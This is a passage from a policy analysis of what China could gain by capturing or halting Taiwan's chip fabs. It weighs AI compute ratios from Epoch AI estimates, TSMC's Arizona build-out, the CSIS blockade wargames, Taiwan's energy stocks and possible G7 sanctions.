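All of these assets would be worth more if China could make the parts and machines it now lacks. Its most advanced chipmaking still relies on older ASML equipment, which uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and has to print the finest patterns in several passes. But forecasts that assume China's chipmaking will not improve have been unreliable. In 2022 McCallion described SMIC's first 7-nanometre chip as the product of a slow and laborious workaround that SMIC could not use at foreign firms' scale. SMIC has since used that process to make AI chips and the processors for millions of Huawei phones.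 Late in 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights found a Huawei phone processor made on a still finer SMIC process.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year. Former ASML engineers helped build it, partly by reverse engineering and with parts from older ASML machines. It produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. In June 2026 Pham and Scholten also gave 2030 as the earliest date for a working Chinese machine, and said that yield, reliability and large-scale production remained serious problems. ASML had its first prototype in 2001, and the first mass-produced chips made with EUV went on sale in 2019. China should need less time, because it knows the method works and can copy much of it.

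China is making faster progress with other equipment. Chinese companies such as Naura and AMEC sell machines that etch wafers and deposit layers on them. Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that Beijing was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. Chinese photoresist makers are expanding too, according to TrendForce. An occupier could use some of these products in Taiwan, but each would need the same slow testing as a new photoresist.

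The temptation for China to capture Taiwan's leading-edge fabs could be greatest while its own chipmaking is catching up, and almost vanish once it has caught up. China's gain would be roughly the chance of getting the captured lines running, times their yearly advantage over its own fabs, times the number of years that advantage would last. To use invented numbers, if the chance today is 5 per cent and the advantage is 100 units a year for eight years, the gain is 40. If in the early 2030s Chinese engineers could service EUV machines but not yet build them in quantity, the chance might be 40 per cent and the advantage 60 units a year for five years, for a gain of 120. Once China's own fabs had nearly caught up, a 90 per cent chance of an advantage of 5 units a year for two years would give a gain of only 9.

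The ban on selling chipmaking machines to China makes the advantage last longer, but it also lowers the chance that China could run the captured lines, because Chinese crews get no practice with EUV machines.

### Nexperia, a plant cut off from its parent

In the autumn of 2025 the chip company Nexperia split in two. Nexperia is based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, belongs to the Chinese firm Wingtech, and makes simple transistors and diodes that carmakers buy by the billion. Its European fabs produced most of its wafers, and about 70 per cent of the chips made there went to China for packaging, mainly at a plant in Dongguan.

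On 30 September the Dutch government took emergency powers over the company, saying it feared that technology and production would leave Europe. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants on 4 October. Later that month the Dutch head office stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, while the Chinese unit told its staff to follow local managers. Carmakers soon ran short of chips, and Honda cut production in North America. China then began to exempt chips for civilian use from its export ban, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. The two halves of the company remained in dispute.

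The Dongguan plant stayed open, using up stocks and looking for Chinese wafers. By December the press was reporting that Chinese fabs had agreed to cover its 2026 needs for one type of power transistor. The head office warned customers that it could no longer vouch for the quality of the plant's chips. Brake and airbag manufacturers have to take such a warning seriously, even if the chips are good.

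This is evidence that a plant making mature products can lose its parent, its wafers and its head office's approval and still find a way to keep operating within months, if other companies nearby make what it needs. But the Dongguan plant packages simple chips, its staff were in China and stayed at their jobs, and it had not come under missile attack. A captured EUV line would have none of those advantages, and no Chinese supplier could provide what it needed, as Chinese wafer makers did for Nexperia.

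### What the fabs are worth to an invader now

After a contested invasion, China would probably have less than a 10% chance of getting Taiwan's leading-edge chip production lines back to useful output within two years. This figure is a judgement. The machines, engineers and chips China could still use keep F slightly above zero, but F is very small compared with Taiwan's political value. The low odds of restoring production do not change the disruption motive.

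The figure would be much higher, perhaps one in three, if Taiwan surrendered before serious fighting, most engineers stayed and suppliers' governments disagreed about an embargo. Taiwan and its allies can influence some of these conditions in advance. An agreement among the Dutch, Japanese and American governments to stop all service and parts after any forced takeover, including a bloodless one, would lower F without rigging the factories with explosives. China's progress in servicing EUV machines would raise F, even before China made commercial chips with an EUV machine of its own.

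Chinese leaders could be more optimistic than this. Officials who have promised them self-sufficiency for years may be reluctant to admit how much China still can't make. But SMIC's managers have experience running advanced lines without full foreign support, and Beijing can ask them about it.

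## Work out whether stopping Taiwan's chip output would help China in AI

China could gain from attacking Taiwan's fabs even if it never got them running. D, the gain from stopping their supply to the United States, depends on how many AI chips each country already had and how many it could still get after a halt.

### The case for a level field

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argued in August 2025 that stopping Taiwan's chip output would narrow America's lead over China in AI. That lead is already small and rests largely on better chips, nearly all of which come from Taiwan. Export controls keep most of these chips out of China, so America would lose far more computing power than China would. But China's gain from a halt shrinks as TSMC opens plants in Arizona, which gives Beijing a reason to act sooner.

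To show that China is short of chips, they quote the head of Huawei's cloud business, who admitted in 2024 that the country faced "limited computing power". They also report that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, had to delay a model because it lacked chips. This is decent evidence of a shortage, but it doesn't show that China would gain much if its rival lost access to Taiwan's chips.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick worry about timing partly for political reasons. Xi Jinping has ordered the armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027, the Communist Party holds its next congress late that year, and Taiwan and the United States both elect presidents in 2028. Some American AI executives expect human-level AI in the same few years. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick still think politics will matter most to Beijing, with AI as an added incentive.

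*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) goes further, arguing that an invasion would set back Western AI far more than Chinese AI and could turn the West's lead in chips into a decisive Chinese lead. Its main evidence is that China spends as much on chipmaking every year as the United States committed in total under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American fabs. But spending is a poor measure of output, and the paper gives no figures for China's production of AI chips.

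### The arithmetic

Let T be the computing power America gets from Taiwan's fabs each year, and A what it gets from elsewhere. Let H be what China makes at home, and M what it buys from Taiwan, legally or not. America's new supply each year is (T + A)/(H + M) times China's before Taiwan's output stops, and A/H times afterwards.

With invented values of T = 90, A = 10, H = 8 and M = 7, the halt reduces the ratio from 6.7 to 1.25. If export controls had already cut M to zero, the ratio would fall from 12.5 to 1.25. The halt would then improve China's relative position tenfold instead of about fivefold, because China would start further behind and end up in the same place.

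Dividing the ratio before the halt by the ratio after it gives the size of the improvement:

(T + A)/A × H/(H + M)

The first part grows with the share of its chip supply that America loses, and the second is the share that China keeps. A halt therefore helps China relative to America only if China makes a larger share of its AI chips at home than America does. Chip controls raise China's share by cutting M. The ban on selling chipmaking machines lowers it by holding down H, which also leaves China with fewer chips after a halt. The two policies also have opposite effects on China's dependence on Taiwan.

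In the decision rule, C, the cost of attacking, includes the chips China would lose in a war. Someone who has already subtracted M from China's supply to estimate D should leave those chips out of C to avoid counting them twice.

### Estimates for 2026

AI computing power is usually measured in "H100 equivalents". One H100 equivalent is the processing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. An H200 also counts as one H100 equivalent, because it has the same processor with more memory.

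The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips through company accounts and customs records. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported. Epoch AI estimates that this stock tripled during 2025, so data centres must have added about 10 million that year, 2.7 times as many as in 2024.

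| Quantity | 2026 estimate (millions of H100 equivalents) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| World output | 25 | 2.5 times the amount added in 2025 |
| America's supply (T + A) | 18 | 72 per cent of world output |
| China's home output (H) | 0.8 | Huawei at just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's output, plus smaller Chinese firms |
| China's purchases from Taiwan (M) | 0.5 | Smuggled chips and a few licensed H200s |

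Only the American share and the limit on Huawei's output come directly from Epoch AI. The other figures are extrapolations, and any of them could be off by a third or more. The figure for H assumes that Nvidia accounts for about 60 per cent of world output. M is the least certain because there are no public records of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the computing power China had.

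On these figures, America's new supply is about 14 times China's. The effect of a halt on that ratio depends on A, which is close to zero for now. Fabs in Arizona already make some AI chips, but most of the packaging still happens in Taiwan. If all chipmaking and packaging in Taiwan stopped tomorrow, China's 0.8 million would exceed America's new supply until someone could package chips elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues are right that a halt could reverse the balance, if they mean the balance of new chips in the first year or so.

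We can also use these figures to estimate how much the restrictions add to China's gain. The Council on Foreign Relations considered what would happen if America exported three million H200s to China in 2026. With M at 3 million, China would keep 21 per cent of its supply after a halt, compared with 62 per cent with M at 0.5 million. The improvement in China's relative position is therefore about three times as large without those sales, whatever the value of A. Beijing is partly responsible for this difference, because M would more than double if it admitted the roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

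### The chips already installed

If Taiwan's chip output stopped, existing chips would keep running. At the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle alone held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent, counting only chips that the main designers sold to customers in mainland China.

Adding the 2026 estimates to each country's earlier share gives the United States about 28.8 million H100 equivalents at the end of this year and China 2.8 million. The table shows what would happen in the worst case for the United States, where Taiwan's fabs then stopped and it got no new chips.

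| Time since the halt | US-to-China ratio if Chinese output stays at 0.8 million a year | Ratio if Chinese output doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| One year | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Three years | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Five years | 4.2 | 1.0 |

China would need about five years to catch up even if its output doubled every year and America never replaced any Taiwanese chips. If a tenth of chips wore out every year, the three-year figure in the middle column would only drop from 5.5 to about 5.

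Doubling is probably too generous to China. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks three million H200s would exceed what China could make at home until 2028 or 2029, which would fit a rate not far below doubling. Epoch AI is more pessimistic, and expects Huawei's output to be around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked next to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much of it as Huawei and will get 9 times as much computing power out of each gigabyte, a gap of about 99 to 1 in total computing power. If Nvidia keeps growing at its recent pace, 1 per cent of its output in 2028 would be about what Huawei makes now, so Chinese output would hardly have grown.

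America would still lose a great deal. If it kept adding 18 million H100 equivalents a year, it would have about 83 million after three years of peace. A halt would leave it with 29 million, about a third as many. The leading laboratories are used to faster growth than America would have even in peacetime, with OpenAI's computing power growing about fourfold a year. A halt would end this unless the laboratories took over chips that other companies were using. They could do so to some extent, because most of the world's AI computing power is outside the top laboratories.

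So a halt would do much more to slow American AI than to put China ahead. How much Beijing would value that depends on whether it wants to win the AI race or delay it.

### Arizona's missing step

TSMC has been making chips in Phoenix, Arizona, since late 2024, and the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* describes the share of usable chips there as comparable to Taiwan's. Most of the output is probably not for AI. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the plant in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). If a typical Apple processor covers about 100 square millimetres, those chips would take roughly 14,000 wafers a month, compared with the total of about 20,000 a month that TSMC originally planned for the fab.

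In an emergency, the United States could tell TSMC to make AI chips there instead. A wafer yields around 25 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors, which together equal about 60 H100s. At 20,000 wafers a month, the fab could produce some 14 million H100 equivalents a year, nearly four-fifths of what America now gets from all sources. America would need only about 11 million to keep the same share of its supply as China would keep of its own. With 14 million, its lead over China in new supply would be proportionally larger than before the halt.

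The obstacle is packaging, which TSMC still does mostly in Taiwan. TSMC began early construction of its first packaging plant in Arizona only in 2026 and has announced no opening date. In June it signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor, an American packaging company, to expand advanced packaging in Arizona, as Joseph Chen (2026) reported in *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*. In 2025, Amkor said it expected to start production at its new plant there in early 2028.

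Intel's advanced packaging lines in New Mexico and Amkor's in South Korea could serve as stopgaps. But Nvidia designed its processors around TSMC's methods, and adapting them to other lines could easily take a year. The newest memory stacks are also a problem, because the South Korean firm SK Hynix builds them on a base chip from TSMC. TSMC's Arizona site also relies on Taiwan for engineers and many of its masks.

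However, America could match China's 0.8 million H100 equivalents a year with a small domestic packaging line that handles about 1,100 wafers a month.

### When the window closes

| Arizona plant | Status in December 2026 | Production |
|---|---|---|
| First fab (4-nanometre) | In production | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab (3-nanometre) | Building finished | Planned for the third quarter of 2027 |
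| Third fab (2-nanometre and newer) | Under construction | Planned by the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | Early construction | No date announced |
| Fifth fab | Ground broken on 4 December | No date announced |
| First TSMC packaging plant | Early construction | No date announced |

The date for the second fab comes from EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026). The second fab matters for AI because Nvidia's newest processors need a 3-nanometre process, which the first fab doesn't have. Monica Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that TSMC plans to start moving machines into the third fab in September 2027. Volume production usually starts a year or more after the machines arrive, because engineers have to get the line working and customers have to test their designs on it.

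The announced investment totals are a poor guide to any of this. At the ceremony for the fifth fab, Donald Trump said TSMC was investing $365 billion, and the company had to explain that the figure was still $265 billion. In July, when an analyst asked about the timetable, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, replied that it "will depend on the market situation", according to the transcript of the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Wei also said that developing a new process and bringing it to high volume now takes five to seven years. TSMC plans to start making chips with its next process, A14, in 2028, but has not said what year it will do so in Arizona.

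Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the United States was unlikely to have any meaningful independence from Taiwan before 2030. That still looks about right, but China's opportunity will shrink gradually. Its chance to get ahead in new chips by stopping Taiwan's output probably ends in 2028 or 2029, when the first large packaging lines open in Arizona. It could end sooner if companies have already adapted their chips to Intel's or Amkor's lines.

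China will be able to take away most of America's chip supply by halting Taiwan's output until well into the 2030s. Once TSMC has finished every fab it has announced, about 30 per cent of its capacity at 2 nanometres and below will be in Arizona, according to the City of Phoenix. If American buyers still took 72 per cent of world output and could claim everything made in Arizona, they would keep about 42 per cent of their supply after a halt, which would be a severe shortage but far from a total cut-off.

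Like production in Arizona, America's growing stock of installed chips makes a halt less useful to China each year, because America would have more chips to fall back on. That stock was about 11 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 and will likely reach 29 million by the end of 2026.

In the decision rule, a shrinking D makes a later attack less attractive, which lowers S, the value of waiting, and strengthens the case for attacking early. But S also includes everything else that might improve for China with time. Its armed forces and chipmaking might get better, for example, and America might care less about Taiwan once it has its own fabs. D would have to be large for its decline to outweigh all of these.

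### What a war would do to China's own supply

The cases so far assume that H stays constant or grows after the halt, but a war over Taiwan could easily reduce it. Chinese fabs would probably lose the Dutch service and Japanese photoresist they still receive, and China would have to make its AI chips with whatever materials it had stockpiled or could produce. If H fell to zero along with A, neither country would get new chips, and America would keep its tenfold advantage in installed chips.

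*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on an AI risk forum, is more cautious about how much a blockade would do. It suggests that Chinese production would be hard to stop "without just bombing the fabs", which the United States might do if TSMC's fabs had been bombed first. China could retaliate with cyberattacks on American fabs. If both countries lost their fabs, the one with more chips already installed would have the advantage. The post leaves open whether America could bomb the Chinese mainland without starting a nuclear war. An American president would have to be desperate to risk one over factories making a twentieth as many AI chips as Nvidia.

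The post's larger point is that China also depends on Taiwan for much of its computing power, and that America would stop selling it chips and crack down on smuggling once a war began. With M at 0.5 million, China would lose more than a third of its new supply. It would also lose the chips that go into everything else. Epoch AI traced chips through the two economies and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply, including a shock from Taiwan. That estimate covers the whole economy, so it belongs mostly in C. Anyone who looks only at AI chips will overestimate how attractive a halt would be to Beijing.

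China might gain more from threatening to halt Taiwan's chip output than from halting it. The forum post describes a scenario in which Beijing blockades Taiwan or seizes outlying islands to extract concessions, and Washington agrees to relax export controls or even to give China access to technology from TSMC or ASML. Beijing would then have more chips without losing its existing supply. This deal would depend on America valuing its own supply more than keeping chips from China, and on both governments being able to stop before the crisis became a war.

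### Whether Beijing plans on this basis

No public evidence shows that Chinese leaders have made this calculation or planned an attack around it. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say it is debatable whether Xi thinks human-level AI is close, and that Beijing may regard the American excitement as overblown. They argue that Chinese leaders might look for ways to slow America down if they came to believe that China was falling irrevocably behind.

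A government preparing to halt Taiwan's chip output to gain an advantage in AI would want to stockpile chips first. The 879,000 chips that Washington approved would have added about 30 per cent to China's 2.8 million. Nvidia has sent some of them, but Beijing has kept most of those waiting in Hong Kong. It would be more worrying if China suddenly dropped its objections and bought every foreign AI chip and memory stack it could, although it might also do that for ordinary commercial reasons.

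The benefit to China would also depend on timing. If an American breakthrough in AI were a year or two away, the chips already in American data centres might be enough to reach it, and a halt in Taiwan's output would come too late. If it were ten years away, America would have time to build fabs and packaging plants at home. A halt would help China most if the breakthrough were perhaps three to six years off and needed several times as much computing power as America has now. Beijing would have to be fairly sure of both the timing and the computing power needed before it could count on much from D, and the people building the systems disagree about both.

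## Tell apart a quarantine, a blockade and an invasion

The estimates of what China would gain from a halt assumed that all of Taiwan's fabs stopped at once. Some actions China might take against Taiwan would stop them all at once, but others would leave them running for weeks or indefinitely.

In a quarantine, China's coast guard or customs service takes control of ships and aircraft bound for Taiwan and calls this law enforcement. In a blockade, China's armed forces cut the island off. Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, said at a CSIS event on blockades that a blockade is an act of war under international law and a quarantine is not (*Report Launch*, 2025, transcript). Swift thought Beijing could justify a quarantine by alleging breaches of Chinese law, including laws on making or exporting chips. If Taiwan passes its planned law to enforce American export controls,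 Beijing could cite it as an example of such a breach.

| Act | Effect on chip output | Speed | Can it be undone? | Motive it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Little, if China lets fuel and materials through | Days to delay shipments, weeks to affect production | Yes, within days or weeks | Disruption of chosen customers, bargaining |
| Blockade | Falls with the electricity supply, then nearly stops | About two months if nothing gets through | Yes, over weeks or months, if the fabs shut down in good order | Disruption, bargaining |
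| Strike on the fabs | Stops wherever the missiles hit | Immediate | Only over years | Disruption |
| Invasion | Probably stops everywhere | Hours to days | Over years, if at all | Capture, and disruption as a side effect |

Most of these entries are judgements. Chinese troops could seize the fabs only by invading, unless Taiwan surrendered first. An attacker that wanted to disrupt chip production could bomb the power stations that supply the fabs without hitting the fabs themselves.

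### The CSIS blockade games

The best public study of a blockade is *Lights Out?* (Cancian 2025), which reports on 26 wargames that Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel, ran with two co-authors at CSIS. The games were set in 2028, and China could use four levels of force: boarding merchant ships with its coast guard and maritime militia, using submarines and mines, attacking openly at sea, and waging general war. Taiwan and the United States had four levels of their own.

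In 21 of the games, the project's staff fixed both sides' escalation levels and played through 20 weeks. A model calculated for each week how many merchant ships were available, how many got through, and how their cargo affected Taiwan's electricity and economy. Outside experts played the other five games, which covered three to five weeks, and were free to escalate or back down.

The researchers also calculated what would happen if nothing at all reached Taiwan.

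| Week | Fuel | Electricity, compared with normal | Chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Stocks cover all needs | Close to 100% | Normal |
| 3 | Natural gas has run out | 73% | Normal, while other manufacturing halves |
| 9 | Coal has run out | 24% | Virtually none |
| 21 | Oil has run out | 17% | None |

In the model, gas lasted about 10 days, coal seven weeks and oil 20 weeks. The model included power from Taiwan's last nuclear plant, which closed in May 2025, so the real decline would be somewhat steeper.

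China could do most of this damage without its navy. In one game it only boarded and seized ships, while Taiwan kept its forces close to home and America stayed out. Just 13 per cent of the merchant ships got through, and electricity fell below half its normal level by week 9. The amount of fuel China lets in therefore matters most for the fabs, whichever service stops the ships. A "quarantine" that turned back gas tankers would soon have the same effect as a blockade.

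In the war games, Taiwan could defeat the boarding campaign by firing on the Chinese ships. Its air force and navy destroyed hundreds of them in a few weeks, and life on the island was back to normal by week 14. But China would then have to give up or bring in its armed forces, which Taiwan could not cope with alone. Even when Taiwan fought as hard as it could with American weapons, Chinese submarines and mines destroyed about 40 per cent of the ships bound for the island. When American forces helped fight the submarines and mines, electricity was back to normal from week 7.

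Naval forces exchanged fire in all five free games. Two games escalated to the highest level, with American missiles hitting the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles hitting Guam. In two others the players found or discussed a way out of the conflict. In the fifth, the United States seized Chinese merchant ships in distant straits rather than fight near Taiwan.

Two out of five is weak evidence of how likely a real blockade is to lead to general war, because five games are very few, nobody from China took part, and the organisers told players to make the most effective moves they could rather than guess what governments would do. The games are better evidence about how escalation happens. Most teams were reluctant to escalate, but they answered each step with a slightly bigger one, and their opponents often misread the signal.

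### Electricity for the fabs

In the games' model, the Taiwanese government rations electricity and gives chipmakers high priority. They keep their usual power until the island's supply falls to about 40 per cent of normal. The government then cuts electricity for chips and other electronics by 44 per cent, because households need a minimum. When supply falls to 20 per cent of normal, the industry gets only 8 per cent of its usual power and nearly all production stops.

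TSMC uses 9 per cent of Taiwan's electricity, according to CSIS's *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan’s Unique Energy Security Challenge* (2026). Keeping it at full power would take about 12 per cent of the electricity available in week 3 and more than a third in week 9. CSIS expects TSMC's share to reach 15 per cent around 2030. At that level, TSMC would need nearly two-thirds of the electricity available in week 9, leaving just over a third for everything else, including hospitals, water pumps and the homes of 23 million people.

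Power to fabs is also hard to ration. Their clean rooms need filtered air at a steady temperature even when no wafers are moving, so a fab with 44 per cent less power would probably lose more than 44 per cent of its output. TSMC would do better to shut some fabs down completely, in an orderly way, and run the others normally.

Disrupted transport could also stop the supply of chips, even if the fabs still had electricity. The model assumes that production can continue without normal shipping, because fabs need only small amounts of materials and their products are light enough to fly out. But some of the chemicals and gases are hazardous, and civilian aircraft would need special permission to carry them. If China also closed the airspace, finished chips would pile up in Taiwan.

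Bombing the grid would cut Taiwan's electricity faster than waiting for its fuel to run out. In a war game where China did this while American forces could fight only near Taiwan, electricity fell to zero in week 5 and never got back above 10 per cent. The researchers repeated the calculation for a hardened grid, assuming that each bomb did half the damage and repairs went twice as fast. Electricity never fell below 47 per cent and was back to normal by week 20. Those assumptions may be generous, but the result suggests that Taiwan could protect its chip output partly by protecting substations.

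### What the 2026 gas crisis showed

War in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 and tested Taiwan's energy supply. Liquefied natural gas had provided nearly 48 per cent of the island's electricity in 2025, according to Ifri's *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026), and the war cut off the share that came from Qatar. Taiwan replaced 22 Qatari shipments due in March and April, the Taipei Times reported. By May there had been no shortages of electricity or oil, the economy ministry told Bloomberg (*Taiwan Estimates It Has Enough Gas Supply Through September*, 2026).

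Taiwan got through the crisis by buying gas from other countries. In a blockade it might be unable to bring ashore the gas it bought, so the crisis is little evidence of how long the island would hold out. Chen Chung-hsien, deputy head of Taiwan's Energy Administration, told the Taipei Times that if Taiwan kept strategic reserves abroad, it would have to be sure it could bring them in even during hostilities with China.

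Taiwan's fuel stocks have hardly changed since the wargames. It has about 11 days' worth of gas and will require 14 from 2027. CSIS puts coal stocks at 40 days and crude oil at 140, but Taiwan uses very little of its oil to generate electricity. A Taiwanese government think tank estimates that stockpiles and renewables together could keep the island going for more than 40 days without imports, which is close to the seven weeks that coal lasted in the games.

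Taiwan could lose more electricity when its gas ran out than it did in the games, where it diverted coal from industry to power stations and still had a nuclear plant. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, warned in November 2025 that Taiwan could lose up to half of its grid capacity if China restricted its gas supply, according to the Taipei Times.

Taiwan's energy plans would leave its fabs more exposed. By 2030 the government wants to cut coal from 35 to 20 per cent of electricity, keep gas at about half and raise renewables to 30 per cent. The wargamers modelled a similar change, with no nuclear power, less coal and more gas. Electricity fell to 18 per cent of needs by week 8, compared with about 75 per cent with the existing mix. Restarting nuclear reactors would help, but CSIS says none could be running before 2028, and the government had not decided to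 restart any by late November, according to Vigil Consilium's *Can the energy system absorb a prolonged interruption?* (2026).

### Controlling the chips while the fabs run

Beijing might not want the fabs to stop. Chandran (2026), in *Taiwan's chips power the global economy. China holds the leverage*, interviewed Eyck Freymann, a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution who has written a book on defending Taiwan. Freymann argues that Beijing could inspect traffic to and from the island and decide who receives its chips while the fabs keep running. China would gain some of the power of owning the fabs without having to occupy or operate them.

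It would also let China keep its own supply, which it would lose in a general halt. In the earlier invented example, a halt cut the ratio of America's new supply to China's from 6.7 to 1.25. If China stopped only the chips bound for America, America would get 10 units of computing power a year to China's 15, a ratio of about 0.67.

Chip controls would not make this kind of disruption more attractive in relative terms, because China's position would improve tenfold however many chips it had been buying from Taiwan. But the controls would give Beijing something to bargain for, because it could offer to let America's chips through if Washington lifted them.

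Beijing would find it difficult to choose who gets Taiwan's chips. Most leave by air, so a coast guard couldn't intercept them. Beijing could threaten airlines with the loss of their mainland routes, or send fighters to turn back cargo planes, but using fighters would look much less like customs work. Chips sent to Malaysia or Japan could also easily end up in American data centres, just as chips that Washington tries to keep from China now reach it through other countries. And many of the AI chips that China now gets from Taiwan are Nvidia's, which Washington could try to cut off in return.

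*Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023) had already described how such pressure might end in Chinese ownership. In its scenario, China begins months of live-fire exercises around Taiwan in May 2027. It tells ships bound for the island to call first at Chinese ports, and aircraft to land first at Xiamen or Quanzhou. Xi Jinping personally assures TSMC's suppliers and customers that their shipments, and fuel for the power stations that supply the fabs, are safe. Other trade dwindles because insurers warn shipping companies to stay away, and unemployment rises. In August, China's state chip fund and SMIC offer to buy 51 per cent of TSMC, whose market value has fallen from $700 billion to $300 billion. The exercises end if Taiwan accepts the offer.

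Collins and Erickson consider this unlikely but dangerous enough to prepare for. They suggest giving Taiwan's government a "golden share" in TSMC, with the power to veto a takeover. American authorities could also try to cancel share sales made under duress, since American investors held 41 per cent of the shares traded in Taipei and 68 per cent of those traded in New York. These measures would make a forced sale harder to complete but wouldn't affect inspections, which don't depend on who owns the company.

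### Would foreign suppliers keep supplying?

The argument that captured fabs would be useless depends on foreign suppliers refusing to serve them, as they probably would after an invasion. Under a quarantine, TSMC would still be owned by the same shareholders and run by the same engineers. An embargo on supplies to TSMC would punish Taiwan and take chips away from the countries that imposed it.

Beijing could make refusal even harder by continuing to supply chips to the suppliers' countries. If Japan and the Netherlands still got all the chips they wanted while America got none, they would have far more to lose from an embargo than Washington would. Collins and Erickson expect China to use chip supplies to divide the allies in this way. They point out that Western governments were slow to restrict Russian oil after the invasion of Ukraine because they feared the cost at home, and they think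 the world depends far more on TSMC than on Russian oil.

They also suspect that suppliers follow American export controls because they would rather lose business in China than anger Washington. That could change if the United States showed it would not keep the routes to Taiwan open.

Still, suppliers would not accept every arrangement. If Beijing ordered TSMC to make Nvidia's best chips for Chinese companies, the American foreign direct product rule would apply, and Washington could cut off the machines and software that TSMC needs. If China bought the company, governments would also have a clear reason to act. Collins and Erickson note that engineers might leave or work badly. China would therefore find it easier to delay America's chips than to get the best ones for itself.

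The "useless fabs" reply works well against an invasion, less well against a forced sale, and hardly at all against a quarantine that leaves TSMC's owners and staff in place. Governments could strengthen the reply by agreeing in advance how they would respond if China began deciding who got the chips. An embargo on TSMC would be a poor response, because Beijing could blame those governments for the shortage.

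### Why invasion forecasts don't settle the matter

A low probability of invasion is weak evidence that a blockade is unlikely, and weaker evidence that a quarantine is. People who think the danger to Taiwan is small often point out how hard an invasion would be, and they have good evidence. In CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War*, an earlier set of 24 wargames, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated a Chinese landing in most scenarios, though with terrible losses. But a blockade doesn't require China to land an army or hold a city, and in the later games China could cut off the island with coast guard ships if nobody fired at them. If Chinese leaders thought an invasion would fail, they might look harder at a blockade or quarantine.

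Cancian cites a 2024 poll that asked experts to assume China had decided to seek unification by force within five years. Under that assumption, 89 per cent of Taiwanese experts and 64 per cent of American ones thought a blockade likely or very likely. These figures are shares of experts, not the probability of a blockade, and the poll did not measure how likely China was to decide to use force.

Chips could matter more in a decision to quarantine Taiwan than in a decision to invade. In the earlier example, the control made attacking 5 units more attractive, which was small compared with the attack's losses of 48. The same 5 units would matter much more for a quarantine with expected losses of 10. But China would also gain less from a quarantine, since it would be seeking concessions rather than control of the island, and its losses would stay low only if the other side held back. When Taiwanese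 citizens played Taiwan in the free games, they refused to discuss concessions.

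## Count the sanctions China would face and its preparations against them

An attack on Taiwan would put much of China's foreign trade and its savings abroad at risk, even if the fighting stayed away from the mainland. In the decision rule, that loss is part of C, the cost of attacking. Beijing has spent years preparing its economy to withstand foreign sanctions ("sanctions-proofing"). Some critics think the chip controls have reduced the threatened loss further, because the controls already impose part of it.

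### What the G7 could do

Sanctions would come mainly from the Group of Seven (G7): the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada. In the June 2023 report *Sanctioning China in a Taiwan crisis*, the research firm Rhodium Group and the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, expected the G7 to target China's banks, its political and military leaders, and industries that supply its armed forces.

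The mildest bank sanctions would target a small bank that serves the military. The United States imposed similar sanctions on the Bank of Kunlun in 2012 for dealing with Iranian banks. Kunlun lost access to dollars but could still do business with other Chinese banks, so it could keep serving Iran.

At the other extreme, the G7 could freeze the foreign assets of China's central bank and its four largest commercial banks, and bar them from SWIFT, the messaging system for international payments. China could no longer spend the reserves it keeps abroad, and the four commercial banks would lose access to about $586 billion. Trade would be a bigger problem, because in 2022 Chinese companies settled 77 per cent of their $6.8 trillion of foreign trade in currencies other than the yuan, mostly dollars and euros. The report estimates that these sanctions would disrupt at least $3 trillion in trade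 and investment flows.

That $3 trillion is the value of the payments that sanctions would interrupt, not the amount China would lose. Every payment has a foreign party, and many payments would resume through other banks within months. China's trade surplus would keep bringing in dollars, and a weaker yuan would make its exports cheaper.

RAND economists have estimated the loss of output, which is closer to what C should measure. They modelled ten sets of sanctions, and Howard Shatz gave some of the results in RAND's podcast *Deterring China from Attacking Taiwan* (2026). If only the United States and Taiwan imposed sanctions, China's GDP would fall by about 1 per cent a year and America's by about 0.5 per cent. If Japan, Britain, Australia and the European Union joined them in very deep sanctions, China would lose about 2.6 per cent a year. America would lose less than in the first case,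 because the countries imposing sanctions would trade more with one another.

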